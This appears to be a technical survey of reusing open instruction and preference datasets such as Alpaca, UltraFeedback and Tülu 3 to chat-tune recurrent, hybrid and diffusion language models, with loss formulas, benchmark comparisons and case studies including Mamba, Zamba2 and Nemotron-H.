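# Reuse of Open Instruction and Preference Datasets on Non-Transformer Language Models

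## What the open datasets contain and which models count as non-transformers

Open instruction and preference datasets are public collections of prompts and answers that developers use to turn a pretrained language model, which only continues text, into an assistant that answers requests. An instruction dataset pairs each prompt with an answer to imitate. A preference dataset pairs each prompt with a better answer (chosen) and a worse one (rejected). Research groups built most of these datasets between 2023 and 2025 for transformers that generate text in the usual way, from left to right, one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. Transformers are the neural networks behind nearly all well-known chatbots.

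Developers have since used the same files to tune recurrent language models, hybrids of recurrent and transformer layers, and diffusion models, which fill in a whole passage over several rounds. The files contain nothing specific to a network's design, so they are easy to reuse. The resulting assistants may not behave alike, which matters for alignment because some of the records are meant to teach habits such as refusing a dangerous request.

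### From record to tokens

Each record in Alpaca, a dataset from Stanford University, has an instruction and an output, and about 40% also have an input. In one record, the instruction is to cluster a list of items into classes, and the input is apples, oranges, bananas, strawberries, and pineapples. The output puts apples and oranges in class 1, bananas and strawberries in class 2, and pineapples in class 3. This is a poor answer because the grouping follows no apparent principle, but a model trained on the record still learns to imitate it.

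*When Weak LLMs Speak with Confidence, Preference Alignment Gets Stronger* (Afzali, Jeon and Brbić, 2026) defines a preference record as a prompt, a preferred response and a less preferred one. The prompt in a typical example is a question from the Allen Institute for AI, a non-profit laboratory in Seattle, about how illiteracy affects a person's ability to find employment. The file stores two versions of the conversation, under "chosen" and "rejected", and both open with that question.

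A chat template turns either kind of record into a single string. The template in *How Far Can Camels Go?* (Wang, Ivison and colleagues, 2023) puts a user marker before each user message, an assistant marker before each answer, and an end-of-text marker after each answer. The fruit record becomes the user marker, the instruction with its list, the assistant marker, the three classes and the end-of-text marker. A tokenizer then splits the string into tokens and replaces each with an integer. The network receives only these integers. The illiteracy record goes through the template twice, once with each answer, which gives two sequences with the same beginning.

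The choice of template alone has a small effect. In *Tülu 3*, Lambert, Morrison and colleagues (2024) trained the same transformer on the same dataset with each of five templates, and its average score across their tests ranged from 51.6 to 53.0.

### The two training losses

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains a pretrained model to give the answers in an instruction dataset. Wang and colleagues pass the whole sequence through the model but count the loss only on the assistant's tokens. If $t_j$ is the token at position $j$ and $Y$ is the set of answer tokens, the loss is

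$$L_{\text{SFT}} = -\sum_{j:\, t_j \in Y} \log p_\theta(t_j \mid t_{<j}).$$

The model assigns a probability to each token in the answer, given everything before it, and the loss is the sum of the negative logarithms of those probabilities. In the fruit record, only the three classes and the end marker count toward the loss, though the instruction and the list influence the predictions.

This formula can be implemented in different ways, so two laboratories can use the same file and still train on somewhat different signals. For a batch with one answer of $n_1$ tokens and another of $n_2$, training code can divide the total loss by $n_1 + n_2$, which weighs every token equally, or average within each answer first, which weighs every answer equally. Lambert and colleagues traced most of a gap between two training frameworks to this difference.

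Direct preference optimization (DPO) usually comes after SFT. It trains the model to raise the probability of the chosen answer relative to the rejected one, and it measures both against a reference model, a frozen copy from before this stage. For a prompt $x$, a chosen answer $y_c$ and a rejected answer $y_r$,

$$L_{\text{DPO}} = -\log \sigma\!\left(\beta\left[\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_c\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_c\mid x)} - \log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_r\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_r\mid x)}\right]\right),$$

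where $\pi_\theta$ is the model in training, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the reference, $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$, and $\beta$ sets how much a departure from the reference counts.

Suppose the chosen answer has a log-probability of −40 under the model and −42 under the reference, while the rejected answer has −55 and −54. Relative to the reference, the model's log-probability is 2 higher for the chosen answer and 1 lower for the rejected answer, a margin of 3. With $\beta = 0.1$, the scaled margin is 0.3, $\sigma(0.3)$ is about 0.574, and the loss is about 0.554. At the start of training, when the model and reference are identical, the loss is $\log 2$, or 0.693.

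The DPO loss depends only on the margin. If the chosen answer fell to −44 and the rejected one to −59, both would be less likely than under the reference, but the margin would still be 3 and the loss still 0.554. DPO can therefore reduce its loss while making the model less likely to give the answer that the graders preferred.

Lambert and colleagues used a variant that divides each log-ratio by the number of tokens in its answer, to counter graders' tendency to favour long answers. If the chosen answer in the example has 20 tokens and the rejected one has 25, their setting of $\beta = 5$ gives a score of $5 \times (2/20 + 1/25) = 0.7$ and a loss of about 0.403.

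The SFT and DPO losses depend on a model's architecture only through its log-probabilities. An autoregressive model, which generates one token at a time conditioned on the tokens before it, computes the exact log-probability of an answer by summing the log-probabilities of its tokens. Autoregressive recurrent and hybrid models can therefore use both losses unchanged. A diffusion language model has no fixed token order for this sum, so its developers use a different loss for instruction tuning and replace the exact log-probability in DPO with an estimate.

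A formula that carries over unchanged to another architecture may still need different settings. In the Tülu 3 experiments with length-normalised DPO, the average score of one transformer trained on one preference dataset ranged from 46.8 to 57.3, depending on the learning rate, $\beta$ and the number of passes over the data. A recurrent model that does badly with settings chosen for a transformer may therefore only need other settings.

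### The datasets

The table lists the datasets that appear repeatedly in work on non-transformer models. "None separate" means the dataset has no part devoted to safety, though individual records may contain refusals.

| Dataset | Size | Source of prompts | Writer of answers | Grader | Safety data |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca | 52,002 records | OpenAI's text-davinci-003, from 175 human-written examples | text-davinci-003 | None | None separate |
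| ShareGPT | 168,864 conversation blocks in one common copy | Chatbot users | Various models, chiefly ChatGPT | None | None separate |
| UltraChat | About 1.5 million dialogues; about 200,000 in a popular filtered version | ChatGPT | ChatGPT | None | None separate |
| UltraFeedback | 63,967 prompts with four answers each | Six earlier datasets | A pool of 17 models | GPT-4 | None separate |
| OpenHermes 2.5 | About 1 million records | Earlier collections, mostly synthetic | Chiefly GPT-4 | None | None separate |
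| Tülu 2 | About 326,000 records | Earlier datasets, ShareGPT among them | People and OpenAI models | None | None separate |
| Tülu 3, SFT | 939,344 prompts | Public datasets and new synthetic prompts | People, GPT-4o and other models | None | 110,983 prompts |
| Tülu 3, preference | 354,192 pairs | SFT prompts and new ones | A pool of models, including Tülu 3 itself | GPT-4o | Prompts from the SFT safety sets |
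| Dolci Instruct, SFT | 2,152,112 prompts | Tülu 3 sources and many new ones | People, GPT-4.1 and other models | None | 110,295 prompts |
| Dolci Instruct, DPO | 259,922 prompts | Mostly the SFT prompts | Qwen3 32B against Qwen3 0.6B, and a pool of models | A GPT judge for part of the pairs | 26,671 prompts |

Two models trained on different datasets may have seen many of the same prompts, because open datasets often reuse prompts from earlier ones. UltraFeedback took 20,000 prompts from ShareGPT and 10,000 from UltraChat. Tülu 3 took most of its general preference prompts from earlier public sets, including UltraFeedback. Dolci, the post-training data for the Allen Institute's 2025 model family Olmo 3, kept nearly all of Tülu 3's synthetic mathematics prompts.

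Taori, Gulrajani and colleagues (2023) built *Alpaca*, the simplest of these datasets, by prompting text-davinci-003 to write both the tasks and the answers, for less than $500. They warned that they had not designed adequate safety measures and that the model trained on the data was not ready for general use. The dataset's answers are short, averaging 65 tokens by Wang and colleagues' count, compared with 358 in ShareGPT.

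ShareGPT's provenance is less clear. Users posted their chatbot conversations on a website, and the developers of Vicuna, an early chat model, trained on them without releasing their exact dataset. Later work has mostly used a community copy. Lambert and colleagues left ShareGPT out of Tülu 3 because its users had never agreed to the use of their conversations for training, and used WildChat, another collection of real conversations, instead.

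*UltraFeedback* (Cui, Yuan and colleagues, 2024) set the pattern for open preference data. Its answers to each prompt came from four models drawn at random from a pool that ranged from GPT-4 down to Alpaca-7B. GPT-4 then rated every answer from 1 to 5 on instruction-following, truthfulness, honesty and helpfulness. DPO needs pairs rather than ratings, so users of the data average each answer's four ratings, take the top answer as chosen and pick a lower-rated one as rejected. Afzali and colleagues trained on this "binarized" version as recently as 2026.

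UltraFeedback's four ratings do not include safety, and the binarized labels seem to reflect that. *Helpful or Safe?* reports rescoring 500 random UltraFeedback pairs. Two general-purpose reward models (models that score answers) ranked the chosen answer above the rejected one in 73.0% and 74.6% of pairs, while a scorer trained on safety data did so in only 45.2%, slightly below the 50% expected by chance. With one safety scorer and 500 pairs, this is weak evidence that the labels favour unsafe answers, but stronger evidence that they carry little information about safety. Training on UltraFeedback alone is therefore unlikely to make a model safer, whatever its architecture.

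Tülu 3 and Dolci deliberately include safety data from CoCoNot, a set of requests that a model should decline or question, and from WildJailbreak and WildGuardMix, which mix harmful and harmless prompts. Together, these sets make up about 12% of the Tülu 3 SFT prompts and 5% of Dolci's. When Lambert and colleagues removed the safety sets and retrained an 8-billion-parameter transformer, its average on six safety tests fell from 93.1 to 74.7, while most other scores barely moved. The same records should produce a gain of similar size in another architecture, which researchers can test.

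Dolci's preference pairs depart from the UltraFeedback pattern. Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025), in *Olmo 3*, found that a better judge and a more modern pool of models did not improve on their older preference data. They suspected that the answers were all so good that chosen and rejected ones hardly differed. For many Dolci pairs, they therefore had a large model (Qwen3 32B) write the chosen answer and a very small one (Qwen3 0.6B) write the rejected answer, without a judge. For the rest, a GPT model graded several answers, and the team used the worst as the rejected one. Chosen answers still tended to be longer, and in the chat portion the team dropped pairs whose answers differed in length by more than 100 tokens.

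### What the chat benchmarks measure

Reports on tuned models often use three tests. AlpacaEval has 805 open-ended instructions. In the original version, GPT-4 compares each answer with one from text-davinci-003, and the score is the percentage of comparisons the tested model wins. AlpacaEval 2 compares answers with those of a stronger model, GPT-4 Turbo, and usually corrects for answer length. MT-Bench consists of 80 two-turn conversations, which GPT-4 grades from 1 to 10. IFEval uses a program instead of a judge model to check whether answers obey the constraints in its prompts, which are of 25 kinds, such as a fixed number of paragraphs.

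Scores on the judged tests depend on style as well as substance. Wang and colleagues found that scores on the original AlpacaEval rose strongly with the number of different tokens in an answer. Their 13-billion-parameter LLaMA model won 21.9% of comparisons after training on Alpaca and 70.5% after training on ShareGPT, but the two versions differed by only about four points on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge. A recurrent or diffusion model that improves greatly on AlpacaEval may mostly have learned to write longer answers.

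IFEval has a different weakness. Tülu 3 contains almost 30,000 synthetic prompts that cover the same 25 kinds of constraint, and when Lambert and colleagues removed all their synthetic skill-specific data, the IFEval score dropped from 72.8 to 53.6. For a model trained on Tülu 3, IFEval therefore largely measures how well the model learned a task it practised. This makes it quite a good test of whether a new architecture learned from the data, but a poor test of how well the model follows instructions in general. None of the three tests measures whether a model refuses harmful requests.

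### Attention, recurrence and diffusion

Transformers use attention to move information between positions in a text. For each new token, an attention layer computes a query, compares it with the key stored for every earlier token, and takes a weighted average of the values stored with those keys. Every earlier token stays available, but the stored data grows with the length of the text and the total computation grows with its square.

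A recurrent model carries past text forward in a state of fixed size, which it rewrites at every token. One current design is Gated DeltaNet, the recurrent layer of Olmo Hybrid, a 7-billion-parameter sibling of Olmo 3. Merrill, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Olmo Hybrid*, give the update as

$$S_t = S_{t-1}\,\alpha_t\,(I - 2\beta_t k_t k_t^\top) + v_t k_t^\top, \qquad y_t = S_t q_t.$$

The state $S_t$ is a matrix, and $\beta_t$ is unrelated to the $\beta$ of DPO. The factor $\alpha_t$, between 0 and 1, scales down the whole state. The bracket weakens or even reverses the value stored under the key $k_t$. The last term writes the new value $v_t$ under that key, and the query $q_t$ reads the layer's output $y_t$ from the state.

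In the Olmo configuration, one such layer holds about 1 MiB however long the text is, while a common memory-efficient form of attention needs 128 MiB at 32,000 tokens. But as Merrill and colleagues note, recurrent models struggle to copy passages and look up details, because a bounded state cannot hold everything. An assistant could lose a rule given at the start of a long conversation, for example. Some recurrent designs can follow a situation that changes step by step, which transformers cannot do robustly. Gated DeltaNet in the form above has this ability, but Mamba, the best-known state-space model (a kind of recurrent model), does not, so results for one recurrent model need not hold for another.

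Hybrid models combine recurrent layers with attention layers to recover some of the lost recall. Olmo Hybrid has three Gated DeltaNet layers for every attention layer. Other recent examples are NVIDIA's Nemotron-H, Alibaba's Qwen3-Next and Qwen 3.5, and Moonshot's Kimi Linear. Hybrids differ in how much earlier text their attention layers can use. Those in Olmo Hybrid can attend to any earlier token, while the hybrid version in *Gated DeltaNet-2* (2026) uses sliding-window attention, which covers only a limited stretch of text and so keeps the model's memory bounded. The sliding-window layers raised the average on a set of common-sense tests only from 53.1 to 54.0, but such tests use short texts and require little memory.

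Developers train some of these models from scratch and convert others from trained transformers, reusing the transformer's weights as a starting point. A converted model's behaviour may come partly from the original transformer rather than from later training data.

Diffusion language models differ from standard transformers in their training objective and order of generation. The common version starts with a row of blanks where the answer will go. The network predicts all the blanks at once, keeps the predictions with the highest confidence, blanks out the rest and repeats until no blanks remain. In each round, it can use the text on both sides of a blank. The network is usually still a transformer, with attention in both directions, so most diffusion models are "non-transformers" only in a loose sense. If instruction data works well in a diffusion model, that is evidence about the role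 of left-to-right generation, but not much evidence about the role of attention, which can be tested with recurrent models that write from left to right.

### Three senses of transfer, and how to test them

Saying that alignment data "transfers" to a new architecture can mean only that a model can train on the data. The evidence for this is modest. The loss falls, and the tuned model answers in the expected format where the pretrained one rambled. This is expected, since every architecture here takes tokens as input and produces tokens as output.

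It can also mean that the data moves behaviour in the same direction in both architectures. If a transformer refuses more harmful requests after training on Tülu 3, a recurrent model should too. Showing this requires running the same tests on both models before and after tuning. Scores from after tuning are not enough, because the pretrained model may already have had the behaviour.

The strictest reading is that the data produces the same behaviour. The tuned models should then differ no more than repeated runs of one model do, and preferably agree prompt by prompt, because two assistants that each refuse 80% of harmful requests could still disagree on up to 40% of them.

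Showing anything beyond the fact that a model can be trained on a dataset requires a comparison, and a standalone score is a weak basis for one. Wang and colleagues trained four pretrained transformers of about 7 billion parameters on the same mixture of instruction data. Their average scores were 22.2 for OPT, 26.2 for Pythia, 38.3 for LLaMA and 45.7 for LLaMA-2. All four share the same basic architecture, but the models with the higher averages had been pretrained on far more text. If one of the four had been a recurrent model that scored 26, a reader could easily have blamed recurrence for a low score caused by too little pretraining.

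Comparing a matched pair, two models tuned on the same data and alike in most respects other than architecture or generation method, removes most of this trouble. Their pretraining data, size, template and training code should all match, and any remaining difference in scores has to be larger than chance would produce. Lambert and colleagues repeated the same SFT with different random seeds, and average scores ranged from 59.8 to 60.1 for their 8-billion-parameter model but from 70.0 to 72.6 for the 70-billion-parameter one. A two-point gap between a transformer and a hybrid, with one run each, could therefore be due to chance.

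Even well-matched models seldom start with equal scores. Before post-training, the stage that turns a pretrained model into an assistant, Olmo Hybrid scored 41.7 on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of the MMLU knowledge test, and Olmo 3 scored 37.2. A similar 4.5-point gap after post-training would show only that the hybrid had kept its lead, so the change in each model's score is a better measure of the data's effect.

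## Chat tuning of recurrent, state-space and hybrid models trained from scratch

The SFT and DPO losses work unchanged on recurrent and hybrid models that write from left to right, but the log-probabilities come from a different kind of memory. A recurrent model predicts each token from its current state and the latest token. If $S_{t-1}$ is the state just before answer token $y_t$, and $y_0$ is the last token of the prompt, the log-probability of the whole answer is

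$$\log p_\theta(y\mid x)=\sum_{t}\log p_\theta(y_t\mid S_{t-1},\,y_{t-1}).$$

During training, the gradient from errors in the answer flows back through the state to the updates at each prompt token, so the model also learns what to store as it reads. It is trained to retain information only over the distances that occur in the data, so a short Alpaca record doesn't train it to retain an instruction for 30,000 tokens.

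The training code needs some changes. Developers often pack several conversations into one long sequence to save computing time. In a transformer, a mask can stop tokens in one conversation from attending to another, but a recurrent model needs a fresh state at each boundary, or information from the earlier conversation leaks into the next. The learning rate may also need adjusting. Zuo, Velikanov and colleagues (2024) found in *Falcon Mamba* that Mamba was more sensitive to the learning rate than transformers, though they observed this in pretraining.

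### One conversation in two kinds of memory

Suppose an assistant's system prompt contains a customer's order number and an instruction to reply in at most two sentences. The customer pastes in 30,000 tokens of old emails, then asks for the order number.

At the end of the conversation, a transformer still has a key and a value for every token of the system prompt. The current query matches the keys around the order number, and the attention layer returns mostly the values stored there. The model writes the first digit, looks up the digit that followed it, writes that, and so on.

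A recurrent model must select what to keep in its state as it reads the emails, before it reads the question. In a Gated DeltaNet layer, the factor $\alpha_t$ shrinks the state at each token. If it averages 0.9999 over the emails' 30,000 tokens, the order number's trace shrinks to $0.9999^{30{,}000}$, or about 5% of its original strength. The network can learn to hold $\alpha_t$ closer to 1, but the layer also writes values from the emails into the same state. If the keys have 128 components, at most 128 of them can be mutually perpendicular. Any additional keys overlap with others, so reading the value stored under one key also returns traces of other values, and the model may produce a wrong digit. The two-sentence rule is more likely to survive, since it contains little information and matters for every reply. Asking for the order number before pasting the emails would also help, because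 the model could then learn to preserve it.

Falcon Mamba, a 7-billion-parameter model from the Technology Innovation Institute (TII) in Abu Dhabi, has a small memory of this kind. Zuo and colleagues report dimensions that imply 131,072 numbers in each layer's state. At 16 bits each, these take up 256 KiB, about what the attention layer in the earlier Olmo comparison would store for 64 tokens.

In *Repeat After Me*, Jelassi, Brandfonbrener and colleagues (2024) proved that a fixed-size state limits how long a text a model can copy, because a state of $b$ bits can distinguish at most $2^b$ texts. A two-layer transformer, by contrast, can copy strings exponentially long relative to its size. Falcon Mamba's state holds 134 million bits across 64 layers, and a token from its vocabulary takes about 16 bits, so the state could in principle encode some 8 million tokens, far more than an ordinary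 conversation contains. Yet Jelassi and colleagues also found that pretrained transformers were far better than state-space models at copying and retrieving text from the prompt. In ordinary conversations, the difficulty is therefore probably learning to store text exactly and read it back, which suitable training data might make easier.

The weakness affects some tasks more than others. *An Empirical Study of Mamba-based Language Models* (2024) compared 8-billion-parameter models pretrained on the same data. The purely state-space models beat the transformer on average across five common-sense and science tests. But after 1.1 trillion tokens of pretraining, Mamba-2 scored 17 points below the transformer on MMLU with five worked examples in the prompt. The RWKV project, which develops purely recurrent models, also lists tasks that require looking back at earlier text as a weakness of its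 design.

### The first recurrent chat models

The Ravens, RWKV models with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters, were among the earliest recurrent chat models. BlinkDL's *RWKV-4 "Raven"-series Models* lists their training data as Alpaca, CodeAlpaca, Guanaco, GPT4All, ShareGPT "and more", so nobody outside the project can reconstruct the mixture. Their unusual chat template called the user Bob and the assistant Alice, and separated turns with a blank line, which users therefore had to avoid inside messages. The model card has no benchmark scores, so the Ravens show only that a recurrent network can train on these datasets and hold a conversation.

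*Mamba-Chat* (Mattern and Hohr, 2023) was the first chat model built on a state-space architecture. Mattern and Hohr ran SFT on the 2.8-billion-parameter Mamba with 16,000 dialogues from the filtered UltraChat set, and provided a version of the training command for a single graphics card with 24 GB of memory. They did no preference training and published no scores with the code.

Another Mamba experiment is more informative because a well-known transformer was trained with the same recipe. That recipe, Zephyr, comes from the model-hosting company Hugging Face and consists of SFT on about 200,000 UltraChat dialogues, then DPO on binarized UltraFeedback. A developer applied it to a 2.8-billion-parameter Mamba, producing *mamba-2.8b-ultrachat* after SFT and *mamba-2.8b-zephyr* after DPO. Hugging Face's transformer, *zephyr-7b-beta*, started from Mistral 7B. Both DPO runs used the same learning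 rate, three passes over the data and, judging by their logs, a $\beta$ of 0.1. This table shows the changes in log-probability, calculated by dividing the logged rewards by $\beta$.

| After DPO on UltraFeedback | Mamba, 2.8B | Mistral, 7B |
|---|---|---|
| Held-out pairs with a positive margin | 78.6% | 78.1% |
| Held-out loss (0.693 at the start) | 0.500 | 0.750 |
| Training loss near the end | About 0.34 | About 0.005 |
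| Average log-probability change, chosen answer | −4.5 | −45.2 |
| Average log-probability change, rejected answer | −16.1 | −83.2 |

Both models learned to favour the chosen answer in nearly the same share of held-out pairs. In both, the chosen answers also became less likely than under the reference model, which the DPO loss permits. But the transformer moved much further from the reference model and came close to memorising its training pairs. Its held-out loss rose from about 0.53 after the first pass to 0.75 at the end of training.

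The comparison does not show that recurrence caused the Mamba model's restraint. The transformer was also more than twice as large, had different pretraining, and took twice as many update steps because its batches were half the size. The preference data moved both models in the same direction on their training task. It is unknown whether the data changed their conversation similarly, since only the transformer's model card reports an MT-Bench score (7.34).

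Hugging Face had already edited the open data in this recipe, so anyone who reuses the processed files also adopts its editing choices. It filtered UltraChat and found that removing the datasets' "in-built alignment" raised MT-Bench scores, but warned that the resulting model was likely to produce problematic text on request.

Some early chat models are poor evidence because their tuning data is unknown. StripedHyena-Nous is a hybrid of attention and gated convolutions, which can run as a recurrence when the model generates text. The card for Together's *StripedHyena-Nous-7B (SH-N 7B)* (2023) describes the architecture and prompt format but names no tuning dataset. The European Open Source AI Index lists the same data mix, built around the RedPajama pretraining corpus, for both the base and chat models, so the data used for chat tuning remains unclear. Google's RecurrentGemma, a hybrid with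 local attention, could have been a good comparison with the company's Gemma transformers, but Google did not release the tuning data.

TII's *Model card for FalconMamba Instruct model* also describes the tuning data only as "instruction data", and the scores on the card belong to the base model. For a successor released in December 2024, TII pretrained Falcon Mamba on another 1.5 trillion tokens and then tuned it on 1.2 million samples from unnamed sources, covering science, conversation, code and safety, according to its *Falcon3-Mamba-7B-Instruct* (2024). The successor scored 71.7 on IFEval, against 78.8 for Llama 3.1 8B, a transformer from Meta. A model without attention can therefore learn to follow explicit constraints fairly well. However, IFEval prompts are short, so the score is weak evidence of how well the model follows instructions from much earlier in a conversation.

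Falcon Mamba's base model already had some ability to follow instructions before chat tuning began. Zuo and colleagues included a small amount of instruction data, about 3.7% of the mixture, in the last stage of pretraining because they found that it improved Mamba's retrieval from the prompt. The model's IFEval score rose from 24.1 to 33.4 during that stage, though other new data was added at the same time. The base version of Llama 3.1 8B scored 12.7.

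### Zamba2 and the effect of changing the data

Zyphra documented its tuning data much better. Its Zamba2 models consist mainly of Mamba-2 layers, with shared-weight attention blocks inserted at intervals. *The Zamba2 Suite* (Glorioso, Anthony and colleagues, 2024) describes SFT on about 4 million samples from sources including OpenHermes, UltraChat, Infinity-Instruct and Llama-3-Magpie-Pro. Several rounds of DPO followed on more than 200,000 samples, mostly from UltraFeedback, Orca-DPO pairs and OpenHermes-Preference. All of this data was open, and the chat template was the common ChatML format. The table gives the paper's scores for Zamba2 and some of the transformers tested.

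| Model | Kind | MT-Bench | IFEval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zamba2-1.2B-Instruct | Hybrid | 5.45 | 41.3 |
| Llama 3.2 1.2B Instruct | Transformer | 5.41 | 57.4 |
| Zamba2-2.7B-Instruct | Hybrid | 6.95 | 48.0 |
| StableLM Zephyr 3B | Transformer | 5.52 | 37.2 |
| Llama 3.2 3B Instruct | Transformer | 7.37 | 75.3 |
| Zamba2-7B-Instruct | Hybrid | 7.42 | 69.9 |
| Mistral 7B Instruct v0.3 | Transformer | 7.37 | 54.2 |
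| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | Transformer | 8.19 | 78.0 |

The hybrids are close to the Llama models on MT-Bench at the two smaller sizes but well behind on IFEval. It is unlikely that they lag because a compressed memory loses the exact wording of constraints, since Zyphra raised the 7-billion-parameter model's IFEval score from 69.9 to 81.6 by retuning the same base model on different data. The new score is above the 78.1 that Zyphra lists for Llama 3.1 8B. The retuned model, *Zamba2 7B instruct v2*, was trained on SmolTalk, OpenMathInstruct-2 and other sets for SFT, then on part of the Tülu 3 preference mixture for three passes of DPO, and finally on some small preference sets. Its score on a set of hard maths problems also rose, from 13.0 to 17.8, while its score on BIG-Bench Hard, a broad reasoning test, barely changed, from 36.2 to 36.7.

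Since the architecture and pretraining stayed the same, the gain must come from the new data and training settings. Part of it may come from Tülu 3, which includes data that prepares models for IFEval. The first version's deficit could therefore be reduced without changing the hybrid design.

Among transformers, StableLM Zephyr 3B has the tuning data closest to that of the hybrid Zamba2-2.7B-Instruct. Zyphra's *Model Card for Zamba2-2.7B-Instruct* lists UltraChat and Infinity-Instruct for SFT, then binarized UltraFeedback, Orca-DPO pairs and OpenHermesPreferences for DPO. Stability AI's *StableLM Zephyr 3B* used the same UltraChat and UltraFeedback files and the same Orca pairs, but added three other SFT sets and left out Infinity-Instruct and OpenHermesPreferences. The two models look almost like a matched pair, and the hybrid appears to perform clearly better.

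Before chat tuning, however, Zamba2-2.7B already scored much higher on MMLU than the base StableLM (56.0 versus 40.3), according to Glorioso and colleagues. The chat scores also differ between sources. Glorioso and colleagues report an MT-Bench score of 5.52 for StableLM Zephyr, while Stability AI reports 6.64. Zyphra's model card uses the higher figure, multiplied by ten, which reduces the hybrid's lead from 1.43 points to about 0.6 on the original 10-point scale. Stability AI's model scored 6.04 after SFT, so DPO added 0.6 points. Zyphra published no post-SFT score, so we cannot compare how much DPO helped each architecture. These results support the claim that open data can produce a competitive hybrid assistant, but they cannot show that the hybrid learned more from the same data.

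Zamba2 had trouble with long inputs that would not show up in chat scores. Zyphra pretrained the models on sequences of 4,096 tokens, and they failed to find a hidden passkey in inputs slightly longer than that. In the 7-billion-parameter model, rescaling the position signal in the attention blocks extended the usable length to about 17,000 tokens without any training. The limit was therefore at least partly in the attention layers, although the recurrent state would be the obvious explanation. The 2.7-billion-parameter model has no such position signal, and Zyphra extended its usable length to 65,536 tokens by training on longer text.

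### NVIDIA's comparison of a transformer and a hybrid

Among these cases, NVIDIA's comparison reported in *Nemotron-H* (2025) is the closest to a controlled test. Before building its first hybrid assistant, the company pretrained an 8-billion-parameter transformer and a hybrid of similar size on identical datasets. It then gave both the same kind of post-training, with SFT on 20 million code and maths samples and 200,000 general instructions, followed by preference training on 200,000 pairs.

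| Test | Transformer | Hybrid |
|---|---|---|
| Before post-training: MMLU, five examples | 70.3 | 69.9 |
| Before post-training: GSM8K, school maths | 64.8 | 64.1 |
| Before post-training: MBPP+, programming | 53.7 | 54.5 |
| After: MBPP+ | 65.6 | 66.9 |
| After: MMLU, no examples | 68.0 | 67.4 |
| After: MATH, competition problems | 68.8 | 68.5 |
| After: MT-Bench | 7.9 | 8.0 |
| After: IFEval, whole prompts | 74.3 | 74.7 |
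| After: BFCL, calling software tools | 64.3 | 65.4 |

The transformer and the hybrid had nearly equal scores both before and after post-training. On MBPP+, which was tested at both stages, the transformer gained 11.9 points and the hybrid 12.4. With only one final model of each kind, such small differences could easily be chance. *Nemotron-H* also reports similar scores at a length of 131,072 tokens on RULER, a test of finding and combining information in long texts. On these tests, the data transfers in the second sense, moving both architectures in the same direction, and comes reasonably close to transferring in the third. NVIDIA did not compare answers prompt by prompt, so the models may make different mistakes even where their average scores match.

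A design flaw limits what the experiment can show about preference data. NVIDIA tried both DPO and RPO, a related method in which the model learns which answer is better and by how much, then picked the best result for each architecture. The winning transformer had three rounds of RPO and the winning hybrid had two rounds of DPO. The researchers saw only marginal differences between the methods, but readers cannot tell whether one architecture needed more search to reach its score. NVIDIA also does not name most of the data, so outsiders cannot repeat the test. The Olmo pair is better for a comparison on published data.

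The finished assistant, Nemotron-H-8B-Instruct, was trained in more stages. NVIDIA began with SFT on 6 million code and maths samples plus general instructions, then applied RPO to general prompts and later to prompts in the style of IFEval. In the last stage, the model wrote both answers in each pair, so the data was partly specific to this model. NVIDIA also added safety data derived from AEGIS 2.0, an existing dataset, in that stage.

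NVIDIA also prepared the model for long inputs by joining short samples into conversations of up to 512,000 tokens and inserting new turns that refer to much earlier ones. This gives the model practice in retention that short chat records lack. The researchers observed that training at this length also improved RULER scores at shorter lengths, such as 128,000 tokens. The final model, with only four attention layers, scored 91.5 on RULER at 16,384 tokens and 81.7 at 131,072. Over the same range, Llama 3.1 8B fell from 91.6 to 77.7, and Alibaba's transformer Qwen2.5 7B fell from 93.0 to 84.4. Mostly recurrent models therefore need not lose early text, at least when some attention remains and the tuning data includes long conversations.

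On shorter tasks, the assistant scored 74.7 on IFEval and 7.90 on MT-Bench. Llama scored 73.2 and 7.49, and Qwen scored 72.6 and 8.04. The hybrid is therefore competitive, but the two transformers had their own private tuning data, so the comparison can't show why. Scores from different laboratories are even harder to compare. On GSM8K, NVIDIA measured Llama 3.1 8B Instruct at 81.6, while TII reports 19.2 for the same model and 0 for Zamba2-7B-Instruct. Differences in prompt format or in how the test program reads answers are a more likely cause than an inability to do school maths.

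In another comparison, NVIDIA attached the same image encoder to the hybrid Nemotron-H-8B-Instruct and to two transformers, Llama 3.1 8B Instruct and Qwen2.5 7B Instruct. It trained each with the same recipe, which included SFT on 6 million image-text samples from earlier projects. On seven tests with percentage scores, the hybrid finished within 1.6 points of the Qwen version. On MMMU, a set of college-level questions with images, the hybrid scored 51.3, Qwen 51.1 and Llama 44.8. The two transformers differed from each other much more than the hybrid differed from Qwen, which suggests that the choice of starting model mattered more than the presence of recurrent layers. The test cannot isolate architecture, however, because each model had different pretraining and chat tuning.

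### Hybrids in 2026

Later developers of hybrids have relied less on fixed sets of human or chatbot conversations. TII's Falcon-H1R, a reasoning model from January 2026, starts from the 7-billion-parameter Falcon-H1, which combines attention with Mamba. *Falcon-H1R* (2026) reports that the best SFT mixture was mostly maths, with some code and science. Its examples ranged from short replies to very long chains of reasoning, which caused a problem when training was split across many processors.

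Averaging the loss separately on each processor gave too much weight to tokens on processors with short answers, a problem similar to the one in the Tülu 3 experiments. TII corrected the weights, kept the data and architecture the same, and reports 4–10% higher accuracy on a competition maths test throughout early training. An effect of that size from averaging alone could be larger than the differences in NVIDIA's matched experiment.

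The training method changes more in NVIDIA's Nemotron 3 family. *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025) starts with SFT, then applies reinforcement learning in many task environments at once, and then trains with a model of human preferences. For the larger model in *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026), NVIDIA built that preference model from a 235-billion-parameter Qwen3 transformer. A transformer therefore helped shape the hybrid's behaviour without a fixed dataset of chosen and rejected answers.

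In *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026), the student model again starts with SFT, in two stages, the second with sequences of up to 515,000 tokens. Several specialised teacher models then train it on answers that it generates itself. Because each student generates its own training text, a transformer and a hybrid with the same teachers would still not train on identical data. In *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (October 2026), NVIDIA trained both models for a trillion tokens to match the next-larger Nemotron 3 model before post-training, so some of their later behaviour could also come from that larger model.

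NVIDIA has become a source of open tuning data. *NVIDIA Nemotron 3* (2025) promised to release all data that NVIDIA had the right to redistribute, so the published data may be incomplete. NVIDIA released SFT datasets and reinforcement-learning environments with Nemotron 3 Super. Developers can now try tuning transformers on data assembled for hybrids, the reverse of the earlier pattern.

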